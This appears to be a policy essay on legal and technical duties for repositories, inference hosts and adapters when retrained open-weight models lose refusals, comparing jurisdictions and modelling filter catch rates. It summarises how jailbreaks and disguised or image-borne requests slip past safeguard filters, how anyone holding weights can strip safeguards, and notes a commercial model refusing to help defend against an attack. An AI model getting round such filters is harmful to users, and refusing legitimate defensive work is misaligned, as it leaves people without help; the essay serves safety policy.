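| A | The laboratory is established there | Require tests before release, and fine the laboratory | Recall copies that other people have downloaded |
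| B | The servers are there | Order the server company to delete the files | Stop the laboratory from moving to servers elsewhere |
| C | The users are there | Set rules for services offered to its residents, and block those that break them | Collect a fine from a laboratory with no staff or money in C |

Country A has the most direct control over the laboratory, but it may have little interest in using that control if all the harm happens in C. Country B's control is real but short-lived, since copying an eight-billion-parameter model to another country takes minutes. Country C has the strongest reason to act, but it usually has difficulty enforcing its rules. It can reduce that difficulty by requiring foreign services to appoint a local representative, or by pressuring app stores and payment companies.

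The country where the original developer is based has a fourth, weaker tie. The developer can enforce its licence in court, and the government might have restricted exports of the model. Once anyone can download the weights, neither gives that country much control over the laboratory's version.

If the laboratory also publishes the weights, C could block the download page, but people who already had a copy would not need a service that C could regulate.

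A server's location matters less in regulation and lawsuits than when police want to seize the server or obtain records from it. European and British online safety laws apply to foreign companies that have enough local users or aim their services at local people, wherever their servers are. American courts look at a company's connections to the state where it is sued.

Hugging Face has several of these ties. Its terms describe it as a Delaware corporation (Hugging Face, 2022), and Hassan addressed her letter to its office in Brooklyn. It also has a subsidiary in Paris. In September 2026, Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that NVIDIA, an American chip company, had agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion and would keep the platform open to everyone's models. The sale wouldn't exempt Hugging Face from the laws of the countries where its users live.

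### The European Union

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on companies that store or pass on other people's information. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for information it stores at a user's request unless it knows the information is illegal and fails to act quickly.

Article 16 requires hosts to give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report counts as giving the host knowledge of that content if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A host that removes something must also tell the uploader why. ConductAtlas shows that Hugging Face's policy refers to the Act and gives European users a right to take disputes to an outside body.

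Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Governments can still order a host to deal with particular illegal content. Article 7 protects hosts that choose to look for illegal material, so a repository wouldn't lose its protection just because it ran tests in good faith.

A repository fits these rules well, because the weights are information that a user has asked it to store. But the rules concern illegal content, and a model isn't illegal because it refuses less. Suppose that a repository receives three reports:

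- **A model's page shows a sexual image of a real child.** The image is clearly illegal, and the repository has to remove it quickly or risk liability.
- **An uploader offers a model made for producing such images.** National criminal law may ban the model itself. If the report makes that clear, the repository should disable it.
- **A national laboratory's chatbot now refuses 80% of harmful requests, down from 95%.** Nothing in the report is illegal, so the repository can ignore it.

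The third report is the one that matters most for accidental erosion of safety tuning, and the Act gives it no effect.

Repositories that make uploads available to the public have further duties as online platforms, unless they are small companies. They must handle complaints about their decisions and suspend users who often upload clearly illegal content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks. Huang reports that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, which suggests it is well below this threshold. However, the legal count can include visitors without accounts. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

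Article 6's liability shield fits inference hosts less well. They may store a customer's weights, but they also compute answers that no user supplied, so the shield probably doesn't protect them for those answers. Article 8's ban on general monitoring covers the same kinds of service as the shield. If producing an answer isn't one of them, a government might be able to require an inference host to screen every answer, though it couldn't require a repository to inspect every upload. The EU's Court of Justice hasn't settled the point.

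At least one inference host treats the Act as relevant to it. Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)?* names contact points for authorities and users and explains how to report illegal content.

The European Commission opened proceedings under the Act against the social network X after users had its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, produce sexual images of real people. DSA Observatory's *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026) cites an estimate of three million such images in 11 days. X is one of the very large platforms with extra duties, and people were sharing the images on X itself, so the case doesn't show how the Act would apply to an ordinary model host.

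Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reports that the Commission was also examining AI Forensics' findings on Hugging Face and pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The AI Act's new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent may help, but Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, argues that it could miss tools hosted on repositories instead of sold as apps. The law does cover more than apps, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face supplies a system that somebody else built and uploaded, or only stores it. The AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's liability shield in place, which favours Hugging Face where it only stores the files, but its position is weaker where it also runs them.

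Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier doubted that an explicit ban was needed. According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, she thought existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were enough to secure a degree of compliance.

An EU country can't easily go further on its own. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled against Austria, which had imposed general duties on communication platforms established in other member states. A platform answers mostly to the country where it is established, and other member states can act against it only in specific cases. If countries A and C in the example were both in the EU, C's law couldn't simply require all chatbots from A to pass a refusal test. A host from outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in a member state, and that state then supervises the host.

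### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 probably applies to large model repositories, although Parliament wrote it with social networks in mind. The Act covers services where users can come across content that other users uploaded, and defines content to include "data of any description". Model weights are data, and users upload them for others. The Act covers a foreign service if it has a significant number of British users, if it targets Britain, or if people in Britain can use it and it poses a material risk of significant harm there.

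A repository in this position must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content once it knows about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. As in the EU, a model isn't illegal content just because it refuses fewer requests. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing or supplying image generators made for producing child sexual abuse material. Under such a law, repositories would have to remove this narrow class of models but wouldn't have to test the others they host.

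The original Act left a gap for inference hosts. In a 2024 letter to AI companies, Ofcom explained that the Act covers a site if users can create chatbots and share them with others. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography could fall outside it. The Act therefore covered repositories more clearly than private chatbots, even though a company running a chatbot can see much more than one running a repository. In early 2026, the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

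Australia's industry standard on the most serious illegal material, in force since December 2024, has rules written specifically for both "model distribution platforms" and services that run models capable of generating such material. It applies to services with users in Australia. In November 2025, the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were misusing models. The changed terms require uploaders to minimise the risk of child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. The regulator's guide for the public, *Hugging Face*, notes continuing reports of harmful models on the platform and describes the company's scans for malicious code.

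This illustrates country C's power. An Australian regulator persuaded an American company to change its terms for uploaders everywhere, without needing control of the servers. But the demand was narrow and concerned material that almost every country bans. A demand that repositories test all models for refusals might therefore meet much more resistance.

### The United States

American law protects repository hosts strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service provider as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user uploads a retrained model and another user misuses it, the repository can argue that the weights are the uploader's information. Unlike the European rule, Section 230 can protect a host that knew about harmful material and left it up. It doesn't protect hosts from federal criminal law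 or intellectual property claims.

Courts are still working out the limits of this protection. It covers only information from somebody else, and a company that helps develop the harmful part can lose it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over the design of an app feature because the claim didn't depend on treating the company as a publisher. Somebody suing a repository might similarly challenge how it promotes or runs models, but simply storing and listing a file would be much harder to challenge.

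The argument for Section 230 protection is weaker still for an inference host, because its computers generate the answer when the user asks for it. The user supplied the prompt and another company may have supplied the weights, but the host may count as having helped develop the result. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that they didn't intend it to cover generative AI. Courts don't have to agree, and the question remains unsettled. A laboratory that both retrained the model and runs it would have an especially poor case, because it shaped the answers itself.

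Even if a host lost Section 230 protection, a plaintiff would still have to show that the host owed them a duty and caused the harm.

Two narrower federal laws apply to certain images. One requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but expressly doesn't require them to search for it. The other, the Take It Down Act of 2025, requires certain platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act could apply to a picture on a model's page if the repository counts as such a platform, but it doesn't require anyone to remove the model that made the picture.

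### Free speech and exports

The First Amendment's protection of free speech could prevent Congress from regulating repositories much further. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A lawyer for a repository would argue that weights are like code, so a ban on publishing a model is a ban on speech.

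The comparison isn't perfect, because people can read source code but nobody can learn much from reading eight billion numbers. Code also does things, and that can justify restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the government was targeting what the program did. The same argument could support a rule against models that help with cyberattacks, but a rule requiring models to refuse to express particular opinions would be much more likely to be struck down.

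In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for having obscene books in their shops even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court feared that booksellers would stock only the books they had read. A law that punished hosts for every dangerous model among three million might have the same effect, since a host would probably remove any model it hadn't tested. A law that required hosts to act when they know a specific model is dangerous would be easier to defend.

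Inference hosts can also claim speech protection for their models' answers, but early signs are less favourable. In 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI to continue, and wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling does not bind other courts.

American export controls generally don't apply to technology or software published for anyone to obtain, including ordinary open-weight models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted exports of some very powerful models' weights but excluded weights that developers had published. The department announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

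The controls could affect a cloud company more than a repository, which has no comparable role in training. In May 2025 the department also warned that providing computing power to train models may require a licence if the provider knows the model is for weapons of mass destruction or certain military intelligence uses. A year earlier, it had proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs that could assist cyberattacks. Separate sanctions can forbid either kind of host from serving certain people, companies or places, regardless of which requests the model refuses.

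### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on advanced AI, none of them mainly about hosts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | What it requires |
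|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government staff inside AI companies | Government safety standards, with liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

The duties that Hashim and colleagues describe fall on the developers of the most advanced models. A repository that stores a retrained eight-billion-parameter model would have no new duties. An inference host would be affected only if it also developed the most advanced models, as several of the largest hosts do. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect.

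The power to block models could still affect hosts indirectly. If the government blocked an open-weight model after its release, an order to the developer would leave thousands of copies online. The government would then want repositories to remove them, and would face the First Amendment arguments. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states could impose duties on hosts in the meantime, within the limits of Section 230.

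An earlier draft similarly focused on developers of powerful models and left out most companies that merely deploy them, as PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported in June. IAPP's *A view from DC* found that the same framework covered open models only as a subject for cybersecurity studies.

### China's refusal test

China regulates the company that offers the service. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China and make the provider responsible for the content its model generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law, for example by suspending their service. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment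 and register with the authorities before launch.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use its requirements when deciding whether to register a service. It includes two tests of refusal:

- **Questions the model should refuse.** The provider needs a bank of at least 500 and tests the model on a random sample of at least 300. The model has to refuse at least 95%.
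- **Questions the model should answer.** The bank and sample have the same minimum sizes. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

A third test checks ordinary answers. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

The pairing makes sense because a model can't pass by refusing everything. But 300 questions is a small sample. A model has to refuse at least 285 of them to pass, and one that would refuse 93% of all such questions has about a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck. The test would detect a severe drop in refusals, since a model that had fallen from 95% to 80% would almost certainly fail. It would often miss a small drop, particularly if the parent model started close to 100%.

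The questions also limit what a pass means. The refusal bank has to cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight concern "core socialist values", which include terrorism and violence as well as challenges to the political system, and the other nine concern discrimination. A model could pass by reliably refusing political questions and still explain how to break into a company's network. Another country could use the same test structure with different questions.

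The duty is useful for retrained models because it doesn't depend on how much training somebody did. A Chinese company that continued the pre-training of an open-weight model on a billion tokens of news and offered the result to the public would be responsible for the model's answers.

The Measures apply differently to repositories. Storing weights for download isn't obviously a generative AI service, and the Measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Domestic repositories still have to follow China's general rules on illegal online content, which are broader than the European ones and depend less on whether the host has been notified. A company that downloads a model from a repository and offers it as a chatbot takes on the main duties itself.

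A country that can't enforce its rules against a foreign host can still block access to it. China's Measures allow the authorities to have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules, and people in mainland China lost normal access to Hugging Face in 2023. Chinese developers still publish their models on Hugging Face, and anyone outside China can download them, retrain them and offer them without putting them through the refusal test.

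## Which screening duties does the evidence support?

The evidence best supports two duties. Companies that run models for the public should screen requests and answers, however well the model refuses harmful requests, and developers who retrain a model should publish safety test results from before and after retraining. Screening protects users even when nobody knows that a model has lost some of its refusals. The case for requiring repositories to test the models they host is much weaker, except for a small number of very capable or popular models.

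The table sets out five possible duties. An adapter here is whoever retrains a model, such as the national laboratory.

| Duty | Harm it addresses | Who pays | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters publish before-and-after safety tests | Lost refusals that nobody has noticed | The adapter | Choose an easy test, or publish the best of several runs |
| Repositories test or label popular or highly capable derivatives | The spread of a model that has become more dangerous | The repository | Upload the model again under another name, or elsewhere |
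| Repositories act on notices | Models that are illegal or that their pages misdescribe | The repository, and people who report models | Upload the model again |
| Inference hosts screen requests and answers | Harmful answers to the host's own users | The host, and users who meet false alarms | Disguise the request, go abroad or run the model privately |
| Hosts presume that a derivative has no safeguards until someone tests it | Misplaced trust in the original developer's safety tuning | The host, or an adapter that wants lighter treatment | Pass the derivative off as the original |

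### What a filter would catch

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The original model fulfils 15% of the harmful requests, or 150. After retraining, it fulfils 30%, or 300. These rates are close to those Chae and colleagues measured when they tested Llama 3 8B and a related Thai model with jailbreaks.

The host now adds a filter, a separate model that classifies requests and answers as harmful or harmless. If the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones, regardless of what the chatbot would have done with them, then

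harmful answers = 1,000 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.90) = 30

So the retrained model with a filter gives far fewer harmful answers than the original model without one. Even a filter that caught half of the harmful answers would bring the number back to 150. Restoring the lost refusals as well as using the first filter would reduce the number from 30 to 15.

Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the chatbot and the filter fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about layered defences in general. In the worst case, the chatbot would fulfil all 100 harmful requests that the filter misses. That is more than three times the first estimate, but still fewer harmful answers than the original model gave.

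*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven real safeguards and found that they tended to fail together, apparently in large part because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The catch rate also depended on the kind of attack. A filter cut the success rate of one kind from 74% to 3%, but another kind succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the effort.

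A host should therefore measure how many harmful requests its filter blocks without the model's help. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the requests a filter blocked separately from those the model behind it refused. Of 100 disguised harmful requests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44. If a host credited the filter with all of these and then switched to a retrained model that refused less, more harmful requests would get through than it expected. The filter couldn't read images, so it blocked none of the requests that arrived in that form.

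Language is probably the biggest weakness for a national model. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its small multilingual filter, which anyone can download, missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English but 22.2% in Hindi. In the example, those rates would let through 14 harmful answers a day in English and 67 in Hindi. A filter could easily do worse in Twi or Hausa, which have fewer speakers and less text online than Hindi.

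The non-profit Partnership on AI supports this duty in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which it drew up after a 2024 workshop with GitHub. It argues that services that run models should monitor their use directly, because they can see and control it, while monitoring downloaded models may not be feasible. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction on technical grounds in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off an external filter, so a filter is reliable only on a machine that the host controls.

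### False alarms, cost and privacy

The filter also flags some harmless requests. If it flags 1% of the other 999,000, it would raise 9,990 false alarms a day. That is about 11 for every harmful request it catches, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

This ratio depends on how common misuse is. If 10% of a service's requests were harmful, 91% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Screening is therefore easiest to justify for services that attract misuse, such as the image-editing tools where Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded mostly sexual requests.

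A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for a filter that covers every kind of harm. On a benchmark in 17 languages, the *HaloGuard 2.0* filter flagged about 6% of harmless answers, which would mean about 60,000 false alarms a day in the example. *Exstill* (2026), from a company that promotes its own filters, reports that three public filters flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless test items. Rates in normal use should be lower, because benchmarks contain many more borderline cases than ordinary conversation.

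Narrow filters do much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. A country could reasonably begin by requiring hosts to screen for a short list of serious harms, and leave insults and rudeness to the host's own rules.

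The law would have to limit missed harm as well as false alarms, because a filter can avoid nearly all false alarms by flagging almost nothing. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares multilingual filters, highlights low false-alarm rates only among filters that catch at least half of the harmful content. Half also happens to be the catch rate that would cancel the extra harm in the example.

People whose requests are wrongly flagged may have urgent reasons for asking. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to respond to an attack after a commercial model refused to help. Security staff, doctors and researchers often need to ask about the same things as people who mean harm. A screening duty should let hosts make exceptions for customers whose work they have checked, and give everyone else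 a way to appeal.

The loss of privacy is the more serious drawback. Screening software reads every message, including questions about illnesses, legal trouble and politics, and some people will stop asking them. The law can reduce this problem by requiring hosts to delete the filter's records of unflagged messages immediately and by restricting who may read the flagged messages. A government could also extend the list of harms to cover criticism of itself, and there is no technical solution to that.

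Human review would also be expensive. If staff spent one minute on each of the roughly 10,900 flagged requests in the example, they would need about 180 hours a day, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. Cunningham and colleagues reduce computing use and false alarms by filtering in two stages. A filter that needs little computing power checks every conversation and passes about 10% to a more accurate one. The system blocks a conversation only if the second filter also flags it.

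In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that reads hidden states the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. An inference host could build one for a retrained model. Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original models, and at the last token of each request these probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every fine-tuned version. A host might therefore train one probe on a parent model and use it for all the models derived from it. That accuracy is too low for blocking requests outright but would suit a first stage. Nobody seems to have tried reusing a parent model's probe after continued pre-training, and the probes were less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources.

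### Tests by whoever retrains the model

Before-and-after tests are useful because nobody can reliably predict from the training recipe how much of its safety tuning a model will lose. In 4 of Cao and colleagues' 40 combinations of model and dataset, refusals weakened by at least 10 points with some random seeds but not with others. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that standard evaluations often miss accidental weakening.

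Support for such tests also comes from China, where much of the best open-weight development takes place. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists the accidental loss of safeguards as a separate risk and recommends new tests after any material change to a model's training data, tuning methods, architecture or use of tools. The framework covers only models near the frontier, but the reasoning applies equally to smaller ones.

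Some adapters already publish comparisons. AI Singapore's report on *SEA-LION-v4.8* gives safety scores in seven Southeast Asian languages next to those of the models it started from. The larger version scored better than its parent in Burmese, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) also found that earlier SEA-LION models gave safe responses more often than their parents in scenarios about local culture. These results show that a published comparison can favor the adapted model. They don't show that regional text itself improves safety, because they reflect all the training the models received.

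A test in two languages would cost only a few thousand dollars, by the estimate given earlier. Partnership on AI gives the original developer the main responsibility for safety evaluations and whoever adapts the model a secondary one. For accidental erosion, reversing these roles makes more sense, because the original developer doesn't have the retrained weights before their release.

Private prompts and independent checks would make it harder to cheat, but anonymous uploaders could ignore the duty to publish scores. A published score protects no one until a host or customer acts on it, so the duty works best alongside screening.

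### What repositories can usefully do

A repository cannot feasibly test every model it hosts. Testing costs about $1,000 per model, including human checks. At that price, testing the 1,000 most downloaded derivatives would cost roughly $1 million, which a company like Hugging Face could afford, but testing all three million of its models would cost $3 billion.

The repository should test very capable derivatives for dangerous knowledge rather than for refusals. Labeling popular but less capable derivatives as untested, or as refusing less than their parent models, would help honest developers choose. Nobody seems to have measured whether such labels change what developers download.

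Labels can also get lost. Tse and colleagues note that the original model's restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when people upload derivatives. The repository would have to work out which models each upload was derived from and attach the label itself, rather than rely on uploaders to copy it.

Partnership on AI suggests that repositories could review the documentation of certain models before publishing them, but it gives two reasons for caution. Developers often upload many unfinished versions, and reviews would slow this process down. A repository that approves each upload could also start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral service.

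Acting on notices is cheaper, and European law already requires it for illegal content. Partnership on AI recommends structured reporting forms and consequences ranging from a warning to account closure. These measures affect people who upload models more than people who download them, because hosts can enforce them only against users who log in. A legal duty would also need a clearer rule about what to remove than the one behind the uneven removals that Stokel-Walker reported at Hugging Face.

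Notices rarely help with accidental loss of safety tuning, because users of a national chatbot have no reason to compare it with its parent model. A country could still make notices more useful. If somebody shows, with prompts that others can rerun, that a model refuses far less than its page claims, the country could require the repository to correct the label, but not to remove the model.

### Presuming that the safeguards are gone

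A host could also treat every derivative as having no safeguards until somebody tests it. Han and Takahashi's tests support this approach because they showed that model cards are a poor guide to safety.

The presumption makes more sense as a rule about who has to provide the evidence than as a prediction. An adapter that wants its model treated like the original would pay for a test, while a host that doesn't want to wait for one could use its normal filter. As a prediction, the presumption is too pessimistic. Of Cao and colleagues' 138 fine-tuned models, 54 did not become at least 10 points more likely to fulfil harmful requests, though 84 did, and the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues retrained on web text kept most of their safety.

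If inference hosts already have to screen everything, the presumption adds little beyond determining how strict the filter should be, or whether a small host could do without one. Someone who adapts a model might try to pass the derivative off as the original, but comparing cryptographic hashes would expose that. For repositories, the presumption means labelling a model as untested, which takes almost no effort.

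### What should trigger a duty?

The training method is a poor trigger for a screening duty. Training on the same maths problems left refusals intact in most of Cao and colleagues' models but badly weakened them in one. A law that exempted continued pre-training would also exempt training on instruction data when developers call it continued pre-training, as AI Singapore did.

Computing power is a worse basis for screening. Damaging fine-tuning runs can be so short that a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. The EU sets its threshold at one-third of the compute used to train the original model, which almost no one who fine-tunes a model reaches.

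A screening rule that covered only models in less common languages would miss many unsafe models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed commercial models and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, though open-weight derivatives may differ from closed models.

Measured refusal rates come closest to the harm, but they can't trigger a duty until somebody has tested the model. They are also noisy, so a rule triggered by a five-point drop would often apply or not by chance. They work better for deciding what happens after the test, such as how strict a filter the model needs.

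Capability also matters, because a more capable model can do more harm once it stops refusing harmful requests. Tse and colleagues would match the checks to how a release compares with the best closed models, with intensive evaluation for models that exceed them and light measures for models well below. A regulator would have to measure capability directly, because parameter count is an imperfect guide. CFG notes that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and newer small models can match older large ones.

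No single trigger is enough, so a sensible law would use several in order. The refusal test would apply when someone changes a model's weights and offers the modified model to a substantial number of people. The test result would determine how strict the screening has to be, and high capability would trigger a separate test for dangerous knowledge. A student who uploads a modified model that twelve people download would have no duties.

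### Should only added risk count?

Opponents of special rules for open-weight models often argue that a model matters only if it adds risk beyond what existing tools already allow. The best-known version is in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. It counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

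1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they aren't.
2. The risk is greater than from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. The risk comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models that people already have.

A retrained eight-billion-parameter chatbot would probably not meet the second and third conditions. It is smaller than the models NTIA's report covers, and people can already download thousands of models that refuse almost no requests. NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks.

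NTIA's own report gives part of the reply when it warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, adds that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase. If ten national chatbots each gave 150 more harmful answers a day, no single increase would look important, but together they would add 1,500 a day.

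The situation has also changed since 2024. In February 2026, the same review estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so future derivatives may add risks that today's derivatives don't.

The better reply to the marginal-risk argument is that accidental loss of safety tuning mostly affects people who weren't looking for an unsafe model. A teenager who asks a public chatbot about self-harm gets that chatbot's answer, even if an uncensored model is available elsewhere. NTIA designed its marginal-risk test for deciding whether to restrict the release of weights, and screening doesn't restrict release. The argument is therefore a strong objection to keeping small models off repositories but a weak one to screening a public service.

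### Responsibility and control

A second argument is that each party should answer only for what it controls. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), by the founder of the open-source software project Drupal, compares AI with driving, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol each have their own duties. Under his proposal, model developers would be responsible for testing and release, repositories for a model's origin and the integrity of its files, product builders for how they deploy the model, and users for deliberate misuse.

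This evidence supports requiring tests by those who adapt models and screening by inference hosts, who control the weights and the service. It counts against requiring repositories to test whether models refuse harmful requests, since repositories control neither how the models are trained nor how they are used. Buytaert would block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger.

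Dividing responsibility this way can leave gaps. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it hard to say who caused a harm. A laboratory may retrain a model that another company has already modified, and a third company may then compress and run it, so each could blame the one before. If the inference host has a duty that applies whatever happened earlier, this closes the gap for people who use its service, but not for anyone who downloads the model.

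### Moving abroad or running the model at home

Duties on hosts do little if users can easily avoid those hosts. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that this is less of a problem than people assume. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He thinks the real gap is hosts outside American jurisdiction, and he wants cooperation with other countries, particularly China, to close it. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who disagrees, saying that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate users.

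MacCarthy is writing about dangerous models near the frontier. His argument is stronger there because, as NTIA notes, large or heavily used models are more likely to need commercial data centres. An eight-billion-parameter model can run on a good home computer, where no host can monitor it.

Screening could even make things worse if enough people moved. In the filter example, suppose that a share s of the 1,000 harmful requests went to a private model that refuses nothing. The total number of harmful answers would be

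1,000 × s + 30 × (1 − s)

This exceeds the original 300 once s passes about 28%. Below that share, screening still reduces the number of harmful answers. There seems to be no published figure for how many people would move. Most people with an idle or impulsive request probably wouldn't, but the most determined would, so counting answers understates the harm that moves with them.

Anyone who has the weights can deliberately remove a model's safeguards, and no test or filter for accidental loss can prevent that. Such screening still protects people who never meant to use an unsafe model, and it stops some who would misuse a public chatbot but wouldn't set up their own. Tse and colleagues make a similar case for releasing filters alongside open weights. They accept that users can disable these filters, but expect the filters to prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated misuse and give other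 developers something to build on.

### The burden on small languages

Heavy screening duties could do the most harm to the communities that benefit most from open weights. A team adapting a model for a language with 200,000 speakers may have one rented computer and no legal department. It would have to translate the test prompts, find native speakers to check the answers, and use a judge model and a filter that may barely understand the language. If the team gave up, its community would be left with foreign models that nobody had tested in that language either. Buytaert makes the related argument that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

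On the other hand, speakers of small languages have as much right to a safe chatbot as anyone else, and existing safety tuning may work worst in their languages. Exempting models made for them would leave them with the least protection. Foreign companies could also adapt a model cheaply and claim the same exemption.

Public money would solve most of this. A government or a group of neighbouring countries could pay for translated prompts, a shared filter and native-speaking reviewers, and let small teams use them for free. A state could easily afford the several thousand dollars that a volunteer group would struggle to find, and the same prompts would work for every later model in that language. Until those tools exist, a small team could meet its duty by labelling its model as untested, and the screening duty could apply only once a service had a substantial number of users.
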